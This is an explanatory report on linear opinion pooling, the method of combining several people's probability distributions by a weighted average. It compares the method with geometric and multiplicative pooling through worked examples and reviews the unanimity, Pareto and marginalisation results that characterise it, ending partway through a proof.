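# Linear opinion pooling: combining probabilities by weighted average

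## The problem of combining probabilities, and the weighted average

Linear opinion pooling combines several people's probability distributions into one by taking their weighted average. Statisticians, economists, meteorologists and epidemiologists use it to merge expert judgements or the output of forecasting models. Philosophers study it as one answer to what a group should believe when its members disagree. The calculation is simple, but there is a long-running debate about whether a group that wants reasonable opinions should form them this way.

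Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, introduce the problem with a panel of climate experts who must report to a government on whether global temperature will rise by more than one degree Celsius within the next twenty years. One expert gives this a probability of 0.3, another 0.5 and the third 0.7. If all three had said 0.5, the panel could simply report 0.5. Because they disagree, somebody must choose a rule for combining the three numbers into one. The panel could use the plain average, an average that gives more weight to the best-qualified expert, the median, a geometric mean, or the chair's opinion.

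### Worlds, events and profiles

A possible world is a description of how things might turn out, in just as much detail as the question requires. An event is the set of worlds in which it happens. Dietrich and List give a small example built from three yes-or-no questions: whether greenhouse gas concentrations pass a critical threshold, whether concentrations above that threshold cause ice-free Arctic summers, and whether Arctic summers are ice-free. One of the eight combinations of answers is contradictory, because the threshold is passed and passing it causes ice-free summers, but the summers are not ice-free. That leaves seven worlds. The event "Arctic summers are ice-free" is a set of four of them, and there are 128 events in all, including the empty set and the set of all seven worlds.

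A probability function assigns each event a number between 0 and 1. It assigns 1 to the set of all worlds, and it is additive, meaning that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The probabilities of the seven worlds therefore determine the probabilities of all 128 events. A profile lists one probability function for each member, all over the same set of worlds. A pooling function turns every profile into one collective probability function.

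Under this definition, a pooling function takes all the members' probabilities as input, so the group's probability of warming could in principle depend on their opinions about sea ice. But the output must also be additive, and some natural pooling methods don't meet this requirement without adjustment.

Linear pooling is the pooling function

P(A) = w1P1(A) + ... + wnPn(A), for every event A,

where P1 to Pn are the members' probability functions and the weights w1 to wn are fixed, non-negative and sum to 1. The result needs no repair: the set of all worlds gets w1 + ... + wn = 1, and a weighted sum of additive functions is additive. With a weight of one third for each expert, the climate panel's probability of warming is (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.7)/3 = 0.5. If the panel thinks the first expert much the most competent, it might use weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 instead, and the answer becomes 0.18 +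 0.10 + 0.14 = 0.42.

Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, give an example of why one might use unequal weights. Three epidemiologists put the chance that polio will be gone by 2030 at 20%, 60% and 70%. Equal weights give a group probability of 50%. But the third epidemiologist does not work directly on polio, so one might give her a weight of one fifth and the others two fifths each, which lowers the group probability to 46%.

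In the definition, "fixed" means that the same weights apply to every event and every profile. If a panel first looked at the opinions and then gave less weight to the one furthest from the rest, it would still be taking an average of sorts, but its rule would no longer be linear in the opinions, as Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fusion of Probability Density Functions*.

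### Averaging whole distributions

Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as next year's inflation or the number of hospital admissions in a given week. An expert's opinion is then a probability density, a curve whose area over any range is the probability that the quantity falls in that range. The linear rule carries over height by height:

q(x) = w1q1(x) + ... + wnqn(x).

Statisticians call the result a mixture. It works like a two-stage lottery that first picks an expert, with probability equal to that expert's weight, and then draws a value from that expert's curve.

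A weighted average of distributions can have a very different shape from the distributions it combines. Koliander and colleagues pool two bell curves (normal distributions) with equal weights, one with mean −2.5 and the other with mean 2.5. Both have a variance of 1, so each expert is fairly sure of a value that the other thinks very unlikely. The pooled curve has two peaks, one near each expert's best guess, and falls to a low point between them at its mean, 0. The probability that the quantity lies within one unit of that mean is just under 7%, compared with 68% for a single bell curve with the same mean and a variance of 1.

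For weights w1 to wn, means μ1 to μn and variances σ1² to σn², the mean and variance of the pool are

μ = w1μ1 + ... + wnμn

σ² = [w1σ1² + ... + wnσn²] + [w1(μ1 − μ)² + ... + wn(μn − μ)²].

The pool's mean is the weighted average of the members' means. The expected square of the quantity is also a weighted average, of the terms σi² + μi², and subtracting μ² from it gives the variance as the sum of the two brackets. The left bracket is the members' average uncertainty, and the right is the variance of their best guesses, which measures their disagreement. In the two-peaked example these are 1 and 6.25, so the pool's variance is 7.25, although neither expert's exceeds 1. The mean and variance do not fully describe a mixture. A bell curve with mean 0 and variance 7.25 would put about 29% of its probability within one unit of the centre, about four times as much as the pool does.

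Averaging people's probabilities can give a different result from averaging their estimates, as a case by the philosopher David Christensen shows. Elkin and Pettigrew retell it for another purpose. Five people split a restaurant bill. One of them works out in her head that each owes $43, her equally reliable friend gets $45, and both are confident. Christensen thinks each should now give the two answers equal credence. Averaging their probabilities does this and leaves almost no probability on $44, which neither of them arrived at. Averaging their estimates would give exactly $44.

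Forecasters sometimes want a combined curve that lies midway between the individual predictions. In *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty*, Howerton, Runge and colleagues (2023) compare the linear pool with quantile averaging, which averages the values that forecasters place at the 10% mark and does the same at every other percentage. They combine two predictions of case numbers in an epidemic, one centred on 100 with a standard deviation of 10 and the other centred on 120 with a standard deviation of 5. Quantile averaging produces one bell curve centred on 110 with a standard deviation of 7.5. The linear pool has the same mean, but it has two peaks and a standard deviation of about 12.7.

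Howerton and colleagues explain the contrast by what each method assumes about why predictions disagree. Linear pooling treats the predictions as alternative ways the future could go, so the combined distribution should keep the differences between them as real uncertainty. Quantile averaging treats them as noisy estimates of one underlying distribution, so high and low estimates should cancel. Either assumption can be right. If two models differ because one supposes that a new variant will spread and the other that it will not, an outcome halfway between is unlikely, and the combined distribution should have two peaks. If they differ only because each rests on a small sample of the same process, the valley between the peaks is due to sampling error.

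### Two rules that multiply

The main rivals of linear pooling work on worlds and multiply. Geometric pooling, also known as logarithmic pooling, is the rule

P(x) = c × P1(x)^w1 × ... × Pn(x)^wn, for every world x,

where the weights again sum to 1 and c is whatever constant makes the results sum to 1. The constant is a repair of the kind mentioned above. With equal weights, the geometric mean of the three epidemiologists' probabilities is 0.438 for eradication and 0.458 for its failure. These add up to only 0.896, and rescaling turns the first into 0.489, a little below the 0.5 of the linear pool.

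The difference is far greater for the two distant bell curves, whose geometric pool is a single bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. In general, when all the members hold bell curves of the same variance, the geometric pool keeps that variance however far apart the means are, so its width does not reflect the disagreement. Under geometric pooling, any member with positive weight can also veto a world by giving it probability 0, because the product is then 0 whatever the others think. In a linear pool, a zero only lowers the average. If every world is vetoed, geometric pooling gives no answer. Its users therefore normally require every member to give every world a positive probability.

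Multiplicative pooling drops the averaging altogether:

P(x) = c × P0(x) × P1(x) × ... × Pn(x), for every world x.

Here P0 is a calibrating function that does not depend on the profile, and c rescales as before. In the simplest version, P0 is the same for all worlds and has no effect. Suppose there are just two worlds and two members both give an event probability 0.8. The products are 0.64 and 0.04, so the group's probability is 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, which is higher than either member's. Linear and geometric pooling would both give 0.8. Elkin and Pettigrew use the name "multiplicative" more broadly, for any non-negative exponents, which makes geometric pooling a special case. This report uses the name only for the formula above.

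### Learning, independence and scores

The standard way to revise probabilities after learning something is conditionalisation. On learning that E has happened, one replaces P(A) with the probability of A given E, which is P(A and E)/P(E). Suppose an expert gives 0.4 to high greenhouse gas concentrations, 0.5 to ice-free summers and 0.3 to both together. On learning that concentrations are high, the expert raises the probability of ice-free summers from 0.5 to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Two events are probabilistically independent for someone if learning that one has happened would not change their probability for the other, or equivalently if P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). The expert in the example would have treated the two events as independent by giving 0.2 to both together. Independence in this sense depends on the probability function, so two experts can disagree about whether the same events are independent.

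Scores measure how well forecasts match what happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher is better. With natural logarithms, the same forecast scores −0.36 or −1.20. The log score penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily than the Brier score does, since a forecaster who gives probability 0 to something that then happens scores minus infinity. Both scores are proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe.

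Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another by means of the log score. KL(P||Q) is the loss in log score that someone with probabilities P should expect from using Q in their place:

KL(P||Q) = the sum over all worlds x of P(x) × log[P(x)/Q(x)].

KL(P||Q) is 0 when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If P gives an event probability 0.5 and Q gives it 0.9, then KL(P||Q) is about 0.51, while KL(Q||P) is about 0.37. The order can therefore affect which distribution is closest to several others.

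Scores also give a more general form of the split between uncertainty and disagreement. An expert with probability p for an event expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for the climate experts at 0.3 and 0.7 and 0.25 for the one at 0.5. The average is about 0.223. The pooled probability of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.25. The gap of about 0.027 equals the average squared distance of the three opinions from the pool, (0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3. Krüger (2024), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, shows that for every proper score, the uncertainty of the linear pool is the average uncertainty of its members plus their average divergence from the pool. A linear pool can therefore never be more certain than its members are on average. For the log score, the divergence is KL(Pi||P), where Pi is the member's distribution and P is the pool's.

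### What the pooled opinion is for

Whether a pooling function is good depends on what the group wants from it. Elkin and Pettigrew mention using one to summarize expert views for a policymaker, to provide a basis for a decision that a board will answer for, or to help one person take account of other people's opinions. They hold that no single rule suits all these uses. Dietrich and List sort the possibilities by three distinctions, which recur throughout the debate.

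One distinction is between a compromise and a consensus. The climate experts may agree to put 0.5 in the report while still believing 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The pooled number is then a compromise, which they adopt only when they speak or act for the panel. In a consensus, they all adopt the pooled opinion as their own. The rule must then meet a much higher standard, because each expert needs a reason to believe its output.

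Dietrich and List also distinguish procedural from epistemic justification. A procedural defence of a pooling rule appeals to fairness, in the sense that the collective opinion should properly represent the members' opinions, while an epistemic defence appeals to evidence and truth. The two can favour different weights when some members are more competent than others, because fairness may require equal weights even though accuracy requires giving most of the weight to the best-informed members. Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling has a procedural justification but no epistemic one, even if the more competent members get more weight.

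The last distinction is between shared and private information. If the members have pooled all their evidence, their information is shared, and any remaining disagreement comes from interpreting the same evidence differently. If they have never met, each may have private information, so the group together may know more than any one member. Dietrich and List favour geometric pooling for shared information and multiplicative pooling for private information. Most real committees fall somewhere between the two, but a rule that uses only the final probabilities cannot take this into account. If three experts each give a probability of 0.7, such a rule produces the same result whether they read the same report or three different ones.

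### History and standing

Dietrich and List trace linear pooling to the statistician Mervyn Stone in 1961, "or even Laplace", the French mathematician who worked on probability around 1800. Stone, who gave the opinion pool its name, considered a group whose members must act together and agree on how good each outcome would be, but not on how probable it is. He proposed that they average their probability densities and take the action with the highest expected value under the average. An earlier rule by Leonard Savage had depended only on which opinions were present in the group, not on how many people held each of them. Giving each member equal weight corrected this. Further work followed in the 1970s, and by 1986 there was enough for Genest and Zidek to publish a critical review with an annotated bibliography. *Combining Probability Distributions* is still cited in later surveys as the classic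 review. Stone's contemporaries had human experts in mind, but Koliander and colleagues observe that the distributions are now more likely to come from sensors, models or separate data sets.

The rule is widely used in practice. Koliander and colleagues call it the most popular pooling function, and *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes linear and geometric pools as the most widely used ways to aggregate human beliefs. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* lists it as one of two common ways to combine probabilistic predictions, along with quantile averaging. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which collected pandemic projections from many modelling teams, tried two versions, according to *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*. One was an average with equal weights. The other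 dropped the two outermost values before averaging, to narrow the result.

Linear pooling has fared worse as a standard of rationality. Maynard-Reid and Chajewska (2013), in *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs*, which first appeared in 2001, report that specialists had often dismissed it as a norm because it does not commute with conditionalisation, does not preserve the independences that all members accept, and usually relies on ad hoc weights. They thought this dismissal was perhaps too hasty, since the weighted average is exactly right in at least one setting, where each expert's probabilities are the frequencies in a separate batch of data and each weight is that expert's share of the total data. Elkin and Pettigrew doubt that the failure to commute with conditionalisation is a serious problem, but they find the loss of shared independences harder to excuse.

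## Unanimity and non-dictatorship

Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, describe two conditions on a pooling function as "seemingly incontrovertible". Unanimity requires that when all members agree about every world, the pooled opinion is the one they share. Non-dictatorship rules out a function that always repeats one member's opinion, since that would not be pooling. In practice, people usually agree about much less than every world. Two economists with quite different views may still give a recession the same probability, or both think a recession more likely than a boom. Pooling functions differ in how many of these partial agreements they preserve.

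### Four kinds of agreement

The members of a group may agree on

- the whole probability function, so that they give every event the same probability;
- the probability of one event, while they disagree about others;
- which of two events is likelier, though not on how likely either of them is;
- which of two bets is better.

A bet assigns an outcome to each world, so buying insurance and building a dam are both bets in this sense. A utility function u measures how good each outcome is. Member i's expected utility for a bet f, or EUi(f), is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by that member's probabilities for the worlds. Suppose for now that all the members share one utility function and that the group uses it too. Under linear pooling, the group's expected utility for f is

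the sum over all worlds x of [w1P1(x) + ... + wnPn(x)] × u(f(x)) = w1EU1(f) + ... + wnEUn(f).

The group's expected utility is therefore the weighted average of the members' expected utilities. If every member expects at least as much utility from f as from g, so does the group, and if every member strictly prefers f, the group does too.

The other agreements are special cases of this one. Suppose a ticket on A is worth 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then the holder's probability for A. If all members think A is more likely than B, they prefer a ticket on A to a ticket on B, and the group must share that preference. If all members give A a probability of 0.2, they are indifferent between a ticket on A and a sure 0.2. The group must be indifferent too, so its probability for A must also be 0.2. If the members agree on the probability of every event, the group has the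 same probability function as they do.

### What geometric pooling loses

Geometric pooling guarantees only one of these four kinds of agreement, the one on the whole function. If the members agree on the probability of every world, the weighted product for each world equals the agreed probability, so no rescaling is needed. But if they agree on only one world, the rescaling constant also depends on the other worlds, and it can move the group's probability for that world away from the agreed value. The following example has three worlds, two members and equal weights.

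| World | Member 1 | Member 2 | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.274 |
| y | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.363 |
| z | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.363 |

Before rescaling, the geometric means for x, y and z are 0.2, 0.265 and 0.265. Because the members disagree about y and z, those means are about a third lower than the 0.4 that the linear pool gives, while x stays at 0.2. The three means add up to 0.729, and dividing by that total raises x to 0.274. Suppose someone offers a ticket for 0.25 that pays 1 in world x. Each member values the ticket at 0.2 and would refuse it, but the group values it at 0.274 and would buy it.

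The gap grows with the disagreement. If the members hold (0.2, 0.79, 0.01) and (0.2, 0.01, 0.79), the geometric pool gives x a probability of 0.53, making it more likely than not, although both members give it only 0.2. The gap is small in an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, where two people give a dry day probability 0.5 and disagree only about whether any rain would be heavy or light. The pooled probability of a dry day is then 0.52.

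Geometric pooling can also reverse a comparison between events on which both members agree. Suppose there is also a fair spinner with four colours, which both members consider independent of x, y and z. Combining each world with each colour makes twelve finer worlds. The geometric pool over these still gives each colour 0.25 and x 0.274. The group therefore ranks x as more likely than red, even though both members give red 0.25 and x 0.2.

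Multiplicative pooling can change the probabilities even when all members agree on the whole probability function. For example, it can turn two opinions of 0.8 into 0.94. Its defenders consider this a merit when the members hold private evidence.

### From agreement back to the average

Conversely, agreement can imply averaging, as the economist Philippe Mongin showed in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995). He assumes that probabilities are nonatomic, which means that any event with positive probability can be divided into smaller events with positive probability. This holds, for example, if everybody is also uncertain about exactly where a smooth spinner will stop. If the group considers two events equally likely whenever all its members do, then its probability function must have the form a1P1 + ... + anPn, with coefficients that sum to 1.

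Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) give a short proof in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. If all members give an event probability 1/2, they think it as likely as its complement, so the group must also give it 1/2. Suppose one member gives events E and F the same probability, 0.3, and another gives them both 0.6, but the group gives E 0.4 and F 0.5. Because events divide so finely, a theorem of Lyapunov implies that there is an event G whose probability, for each member and for the group, is halfway between those of E and of F's complement. The members then give G probabilities (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 0.5 and (0.6 + 0.4)/2 = 0.5, but the group gives it (0.4 + 0.5)/2 = 0.45, which contradicts the requirement that the group give it 1/2.

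So if each member gives two events the same probability, the group must too. Lyapunov's theorem supplies events whose probabilities lie any fraction of the way between those of two given events, not just halfway. If every member's probability for an event lies a quarter of the way from their probability for E to their probability for F, the group's must as well. Only a linear formula has this property. The members and the group all give the impossible event 0 and the certain event 1, so the formula has no constant term and its coefficients sum to 1.

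Some of these coefficients may be negative. With coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5, if two members give A probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, the group gives it 0.55. If both members give B a probability of 0.52, the group does too, so it considers A likelier than B even though both members consider B likelier. To rule this out, one can impose the stronger condition that the group considers B at least as likely as A whenever all members do. The coefficients are then ordinary non-negative weights. The weights can all be positive if the group must also consider B strictly likelier whenever all members consider it at least as likely and at least one considers it strictly likelier.

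The assumption about finely divisible events is essential when the conditions concern only comparisons of likelihood. On the worlds x, y and z alone, the geometric pool in the table preserves every comparison of events that both members accept, although it is not a weighted average of their opinions. Adding the spinner produces comparisons that both members accept but the pool violates. Bets with freely chosen stakes can reveal the conflict without a spinner. If a probability function is not a weighted average of the members' functions, there is always some bet that every member would accept and a group with that function would refuse.

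These results also concern one profile at a time. They show that each profile has weights that give the group's opinion, but the weights may differ between profiles, whereas linear pooling keeps them fixed. For example, a panel of three might drop the opinion furthest from the other two and average the rest. For each profile this is a weighted average, so it preserves all four kinds of agreement. If the experts give 0.3, 0.5 and 0.68, the panel drops 0.3 and reports 0.59. If the last expert then moves up to 0.72, the panel drops that opinion instead and reports 0.4, so its probability falls even though one expert has become more confident of the event and the other two have not changed their opinions.

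Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, excludes such rules with a monotonicity condition, which requires the person consulting the experts to value a bet at least as highly as before whenever every expert does. Together with respect for unanimous preferences under one shared utility function, this condition makes the value of a bet depend on the experts' expected utilities in the same way at every profile. If the person also maximises expected utility, they must use linear pooling with fixed weights.

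How strongly these derivations support linear pooling depends on how strictly a group must preserve its members' agreements. Mongin came to doubt that one kind of agreement must be preserved. His *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015) describes a case in which members have private evidence and the group should reject their unanimous view of which event is more likely.

### A condition for people with different tastes

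So far the members have shared one utility function. Gilboa and colleagues derive the weighted average for people who differ in both beliefs and tastes. They build on John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem for people who accept the same probabilities. Harsanyi showed that if society is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are, then society's utility function is a linear combination of the members' utility functions.

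Gilboa and colleagues apply Harsanyi's condition only to options whose outcomes have probabilities that everybody agrees on, which they call lotteries. These include a prize that depends on a fair coin, but usually not one that depends on the next election. Society must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever all its members are. Gilboa and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when society's utility function is a linear combination of the members' utility functions and its probability function is a linear combination of the members' probability functions, with coefficients that sum to 1.

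The result about probabilities is surprising because the condition covers only events whose probabilities nobody disputes, yet it determines the form of society's opinion about disputed ones. The proof starts with an event to which everyone gives probability 1/2, and two outcomes, one of which society prefers. One bet gives the preferred outcome if the event happens and the other outcome if it does not, while a second bet swaps the outcomes. All members are indifferent between the two bets, whatever their own tastes, so society must be indifferent too. This requires society to give the event probability 1/2 as well. The rest of the proof proceeds as before. Further conditions are again necessary to make the coefficients non-negative, and the theorem allows one member's beliefs to get all the weight.

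Later work relaxes the assumptions. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, prove a version that covers infinitely many members and members who cannot say which of two events is likelier. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) credits Danan and co-authors with an extension to people who express uncertainty with a set of probability functions instead of one. In that extension, if society must follow unanimous preferences when tastes agree, every function in society's set must be a weighted average of functions from the members' sets.

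### Spurious unanimity

Without the restriction to lotteries, the theorem becomes an impossibility result. The Pareto principle, a basic assumption of welfare economics, requires society to prefer f to g whenever all its members do, whatever their reasons. Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, and then Mongin, found that even if every member maximises expected utility, society cannot in general do all three of the following: satisfy this principle, maximise expected utility and avoid dictatorship.

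Mongin's *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts* contains a version of this result for two people who have different probabilities and whose utility functions are not rescalings of each other. If society follows their unanimous strict preferences, it must adopt both the beliefs and the tastes of one of them. If society must also side with either person whenever the other is indifferent, no solution exists, not even a dictatorship.

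Gilboa and colleagues illustrate the problem with a duel between two gentlemen, either of whom can back down. Each assigns utility 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which would be fatal, and each is 85% sure that he will win. Each man's expected utility from the duel is therefore 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10, so both prefer to fight.

A society that averages the two men's beliefs and tastes with equal weights gives the first man a probability of winning of (0.85 + 0.15)/2 = 0.5. Whoever wins, one man gets a utility of 1 and the other −5, for an average of −2. The expected utility of the duel is therefore −2, and the society prefers no duel, although both men want one.

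One might instead add the two men's expected utilities. The duel then scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, and a unanimous preference always prevails. But no single probability function and utility function can produce the resulting ranking. Suppose each man is 85% sure that he is the quicker shot and that the quicker shot will win. In the worlds where the first man is quicker, his victory contributes 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10 to the sum. In the worlds where he is slower, his victory (perhaps because somebody has tampered with a pistol) contributes 0.15 × 1 + 0.85 × (−5) = −4.10. Somebody who maximises expected utility would multiply the same utility by a non-negative probability in both cases, so the two contributions could not have opposite signs.

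Mongin considers letting the utility of an outcome depend on the world, so that society could welcome the first man's victory in some worlds and regret it in others. The impossibility then disappears, but society's preferences no longer determine its probabilities, because one could raise the probability of a world and shrink all the utilities in it without changing any choice. When Mongin adds enough structure to determine the probabilities again, a more limited version of the impossibility returns.

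He calls agreement like that of the two duellists spurious unanimity, because they share a preference but have opposite reasons for it. His own example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some inhabitants of the poor country want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life. The others, who treasure that way of life, want the bridge because they expect a little convenience and no upheaval. If two people with nonatomic probabilities differ at all in their beliefs, and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite order, there are infinitely many pairs of options on which they agree for opposite reasons.

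According to Mongin, most writers respond by giving up the Pareto principle and keeping the demand that society maximise expected utility. He reaches the same conclusion more directly. He argues that a shared preference does not by itself give an outside observer a reason to adopt it, because the observer has to look at the members' reasons, and under spurious unanimity these conflict. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa made a similar point in 1968 about a panel of experts, who may all prefer one option while their average probabilities and average utilities favour another. Raiffa thought the averages should prevail. Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014) also describe restricting the Pareto principle as a way to make aggregation possible again.

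Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society cannot justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that anybody should stop it. In the later *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2013), Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler give unanimity more force than the restriction to lotteries does. They count a unanimous preference only if some single belief, if everyone held it, would make the choice rational for each of them. The duel fails this test because the first man wants to fight only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, and the second only if the first man's chance is below 1/6.

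The impossibility applies however society forms its beliefs, so it is not specific to averaging probabilities. When experts advise on the facts and someone else sets the aims, everyone can evaluate the options with the same utility function, and linear pooling never overrules a unanimous preference. A committee that must average its members' aims as well as their beliefs will sometimes overrule a preference they all share.

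### Non-dictatorship

A pooling function F is a dictatorship if there is a member i such that F(P1, ..., Pn) = Pi for every profile. Non-dictatorship is the condition that no such member exists. A member whose opinion matches the pool in only some profiles is not a dictator. With equal weights, for example, the climate panel's pooled probability of warming is 0.5, the same as its middle expert's, but that expert is not a dictator because the pooled probability would change if either of the other experts changed their opinion.

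A linear pool is a dictatorship exactly when one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. If a member with weight w gives A a probability of 1 and everyone else gives it 0, the pool gives A a probability of w, which matches that member's opinion only if w = 1. Non-dictatorship therefore constrains the weights but not the form of the rule. For a group of n people, it excludes n linear pools, one for each possible dictator. Unanimity preservation cannot exclude these pools, because when everyone shares an opinion, the dictator's opinion is the shared one.

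Non-dictatorship is also a weak condition. Weights of 0.99 and 0.01 satisfy it, even though opinions of 0.3 and 0.7 then give a pool of 0.304. So do weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which give the third member no influence. Including every member's opinion requires all the weights to be positive. Non-dictatorship matters mostly in combination with other conditions, because several reasonable-looking conditions rule out every linear pool except dictatorships.

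Elkin and Pettigrew trace non-dictatorship to Kenneth Arrow's work in welfare economics. They find it plausible when the pooled opinion is meant to summarise a range of views, or to guide a decision for which all members will be held responsible. They make an exception for groups in which one person knows everything the others know. In an intelligence agency, for example, each officer might see some of the reports while the head sees all of them. If all the staff would draw the same conclusions from the same evidence, the head's opinion already takes account of whatever the officers have learned, so giving the head a weight of 1 seems unobjectionable.

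### A lottery over the members

Every linear pool can be described by the same two-stage lottery as a mixture of curves, which picks member i with probability wi and then uses that member's distribution. Before the draw, the probability of A is the sum, over all members, of wi times member i's probability for A, which is the linear pool. The group's opinion is the one it would be reasonable to hold just before the draw. The group does not make the draw and adopt the chosen member's opinion, since the climate panel would then report 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, depending on the draw.

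The lottery interpretation explains why agreements survive pooling. If every member prefers f to g, then f will be the better bet whoever is picked, so the group can prefer f before the draw. Similarly, the pooled probability of an event always lies between the lowest and highest of the members' probabilities, inclusive. The lottery also shows a limitation of linear pooling. It treats the members' distributions as candidates, one of which the group will use unchanged, rather than as pieces of information that might together support an opinion outside their range.

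A linear pool gives a world probability 0 only if every member with positive weight does. So no member except a dictator can veto a world by giving it probability 0, unlike in a geometric pool. For example, if one of three equally weighted experts gives a world 0 and the other two give it 0.6, the pool gives it (0 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.4.

If everyone must give every world a positive probability, no member has a formal veto under geometric pooling, but a member can still come close to vetoing an event by giving it a very low probability. Suppose two equally weighted members give an event probabilities of 0.9 and one in a million. The geometric pool is about 0.003, whereas the linear pool is about 0.45.

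The absence of a veto also has a drawback, because the group can rule out a world only if every member with positive weight does. If 99 members of a group of 100 give a world probability 0 and the other gives it 0.5, equal weights produce a pooled probability of 0.005. This is sensible caution if the 99 have overlooked something, but a mistake if even one of them has proof that the world is impossible. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises a related objection to the restricted Pareto condition of Gilboa and colleagues. It argues that the worlds people give probability 0 reveal private information, which a planner who knows their beliefs could combine before following their shared preferences.

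## Marginalisation, and why it forces a weighted average

The previous section derived linear pooling from what members agree on. A better-known argument requires that the pooled probability of an event not depend on which other events the panel considers. For example, it would be odd if a panel of forecasters gave one probability of snow when considering snow alone and another when considering both snow and hail. Very few pooling functions meet this requirement for every question.

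### Merging worlds before or after pooling

Suppose two forecasters with equal weights distinguish three kinds of weather for tomorrow: snow, hail, or neither (they ignore the chance of both).

| World | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Hail | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.24 |

Somebody who cares only about snow can merge the last two worlds, hail and neither, into "no snow". They can pool first and then add the group's probabilities of hail and neither, or they can merge the two worlds in each forecaster's own opinion, which gives 0.7 and 0.5, and then pool those. Linear pooling gives 0.6 for "no snow" either way. Geometric pooling gives 0.53 if they pool first and 0.60 if they merge first, so the group's probability of snow is 0.47 or 0.40, depending on the order.

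A pooling rule has the marginalisation property if pooling and then ignoring some distinctions between worlds always gives the same result as ignoring them first and then pooling. The name comes from two-way tables, where the row and column totals are written in the margins. Linear pooling has the property because a weighted average of sums equals the sum of the weighted averages.

The other condition, eventwise independence, limits what the group may take into account. For each event A there must be a function DA such that, for every profile,

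P(A) = DA(P1(A), ..., Pn(A)).

The group's probability for snow may then depend on the members' probabilities for snow, but not on their probabilities for hail. Despite its name, this condition has nothing to do with whether two events are probabilistically independent. Some writers call it the weak setwise function property.

The statistician Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that the two conditions are equivalent. Marginalisation implies eventwise independence because the group must reach the same probability for A after all the worlds in which A happens are merged into one and all the others into another. After the merge, each member's opinion consists of a single number, the probability of A, since the probability of its complement follows. The group's probability for A can therefore depend only on those numbers. Conversely, merging worlds does not change any member's probability for an event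 that can still be described afterwards, so if the group's probability depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, it stays the same too.

### The theorem and its proof

The mathematicians János Aczél and Carl Wagner showed in 1980, and McConway a year later, that if there are at least three worlds and the pooling function must handle every possible profile, the linear pooling functions are the only ones that satisfy both eventwise independence and unanimity preservation. Dietrich and List call the result surprising, because eventwise independence seems to let a group use a different method for each event, such as the median for one and a geometric mean for another.

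The following proof simplifies Koliander and colleagues' proof for densities to fit a finite set of worlds. Let A be any event that leaves out at least one world, and suppose that all members are certain of the same world outside A. They then share a probability function that gives A probability 0, and the group must adopt it too. By eventwise independence, the group must therefore give A probability 0 in every profile in which all members do.

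We next show that the same function applies to all events. Suppose A is a non-empty event, B is a larger event that includes A, and some world lies outside B. For any numbers p1 to pn between 0 and 1, there is a profile in which each member i assigns probability pi to A, 0 to the part of B outside A, and the remaining 1 − pi to worlds outside B. Each member then assigns the same probability to B as to A. The group also assigns 0 to the part of B outside A, so its probabilities for A and B are equal, and DA and DB agree on p1 to pn. Since these numbers were arbitrary, DA and DB are the same function.

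For any two worlds x and y, the event "x or y" leaves out at least one world, because there are at least three. So x has the same function as "x or y", which has the same function as y. All single worlds, and all larger events except the certain one, therefore share one function, D. This means no expert can have more influence over some events than over others.

To show that D is additive, take three worlds x, y and z, and let member i give pi to x, qi to y and the rest to z. The group's probability for "x or y" must equal the sum of its probabilities for x and y. All three events use D, so

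D(p1 + q1, ..., pn + qn) = D(p1, ..., pn) + D(q1, ..., qn),

as long as no pi + qi exceeds 1.

An additive D splits into separate contributions from the members:

D(p1, ..., pn) = D(p1, 0, ..., 0) + ... + D(0, ..., 0, pn).

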